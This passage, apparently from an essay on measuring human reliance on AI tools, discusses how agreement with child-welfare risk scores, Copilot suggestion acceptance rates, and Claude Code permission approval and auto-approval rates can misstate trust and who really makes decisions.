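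But staff who ignored the scores could have produced a similar pattern, because sensible decisions match correct scores more often than wrong ones, even by coincidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly rule this out by showing that staff changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool. The scores therefore had some influence, but the difference in how often staff agreed with correct and incorrect scores does not measure how much of that influence they resisted.

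The default also makes it harder to infer trust from the record. Staff who investigate a family with a very high score may agree with the model, or they may disagree but not think the case worth taking to a supervisor. If a county removed the approval rule, staff might override the model more often without trusting it any less.

### Accepted code

Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot suggest the next few lines while a programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept a suggestion. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions accepted. In *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025) studied the use of Copilot by more than 400 developers at an American software company. The developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines. If both figures cover the same suggestions, the accepted ones were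 on average about half as long as the rejected ones.

Neither figure is a switch fraction. The programmer may have been about to type the same line, in which case accepting it only saves time. The programmer may also reject a suggestion but use its idea in a different version.

People sometimes accept a suggestion without approving of it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues studied 21 programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* (2024) and found that they sometimes accepted code first and thought about it later. A programmer who wants only two lines of a ten-line suggestion might also accept it all because deleting the other eight is quicker than typing the two. To tell which suggestions programmers approved of, a company would have to check how much of the accepted code remains after an hour or a week, and even then some unread code would remain because nobody looked at it again.

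### Letting an agent act

An agent that edits files and runs commands can ask for permission before each action. The measure closest to agreement is the approval rate, the share of requests the user grants. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of requests, and warned that people who approve so many may stop reading them.

The default settings have a large effect on the approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests. The user approves all 60 requests for harmless actions and refuses 7 of the other 40, so the approval rate is 93%. If the developer changes the software so that harmless actions no longer need permission, the user approves 33 of 40 requests and the rate falls to 82.5%, although the user's decisions on those 40 requests are the same.

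Users can also let the agent act without asking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Both trends make sense if people stop checking every step in advance and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a simpler explanation than trust and doubt both growing with experience. People who disliked the agent may also have given up before they became experienced, which would raise the rate of automatic approval among those who stayed.

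Counting who makes each decision avoids some of these problems but can miss what influenced the decision. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people made most of the planning decisions, while the agent made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes the usual assumption that experts who use an agent still make the decisions that matter. In the trial with the farming cooperative, the analyst made the planning decision of whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of cost. A session log would seem to confirm the assumption because it would record the analyst's choice, but it would not show that the analyst would probably have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way.
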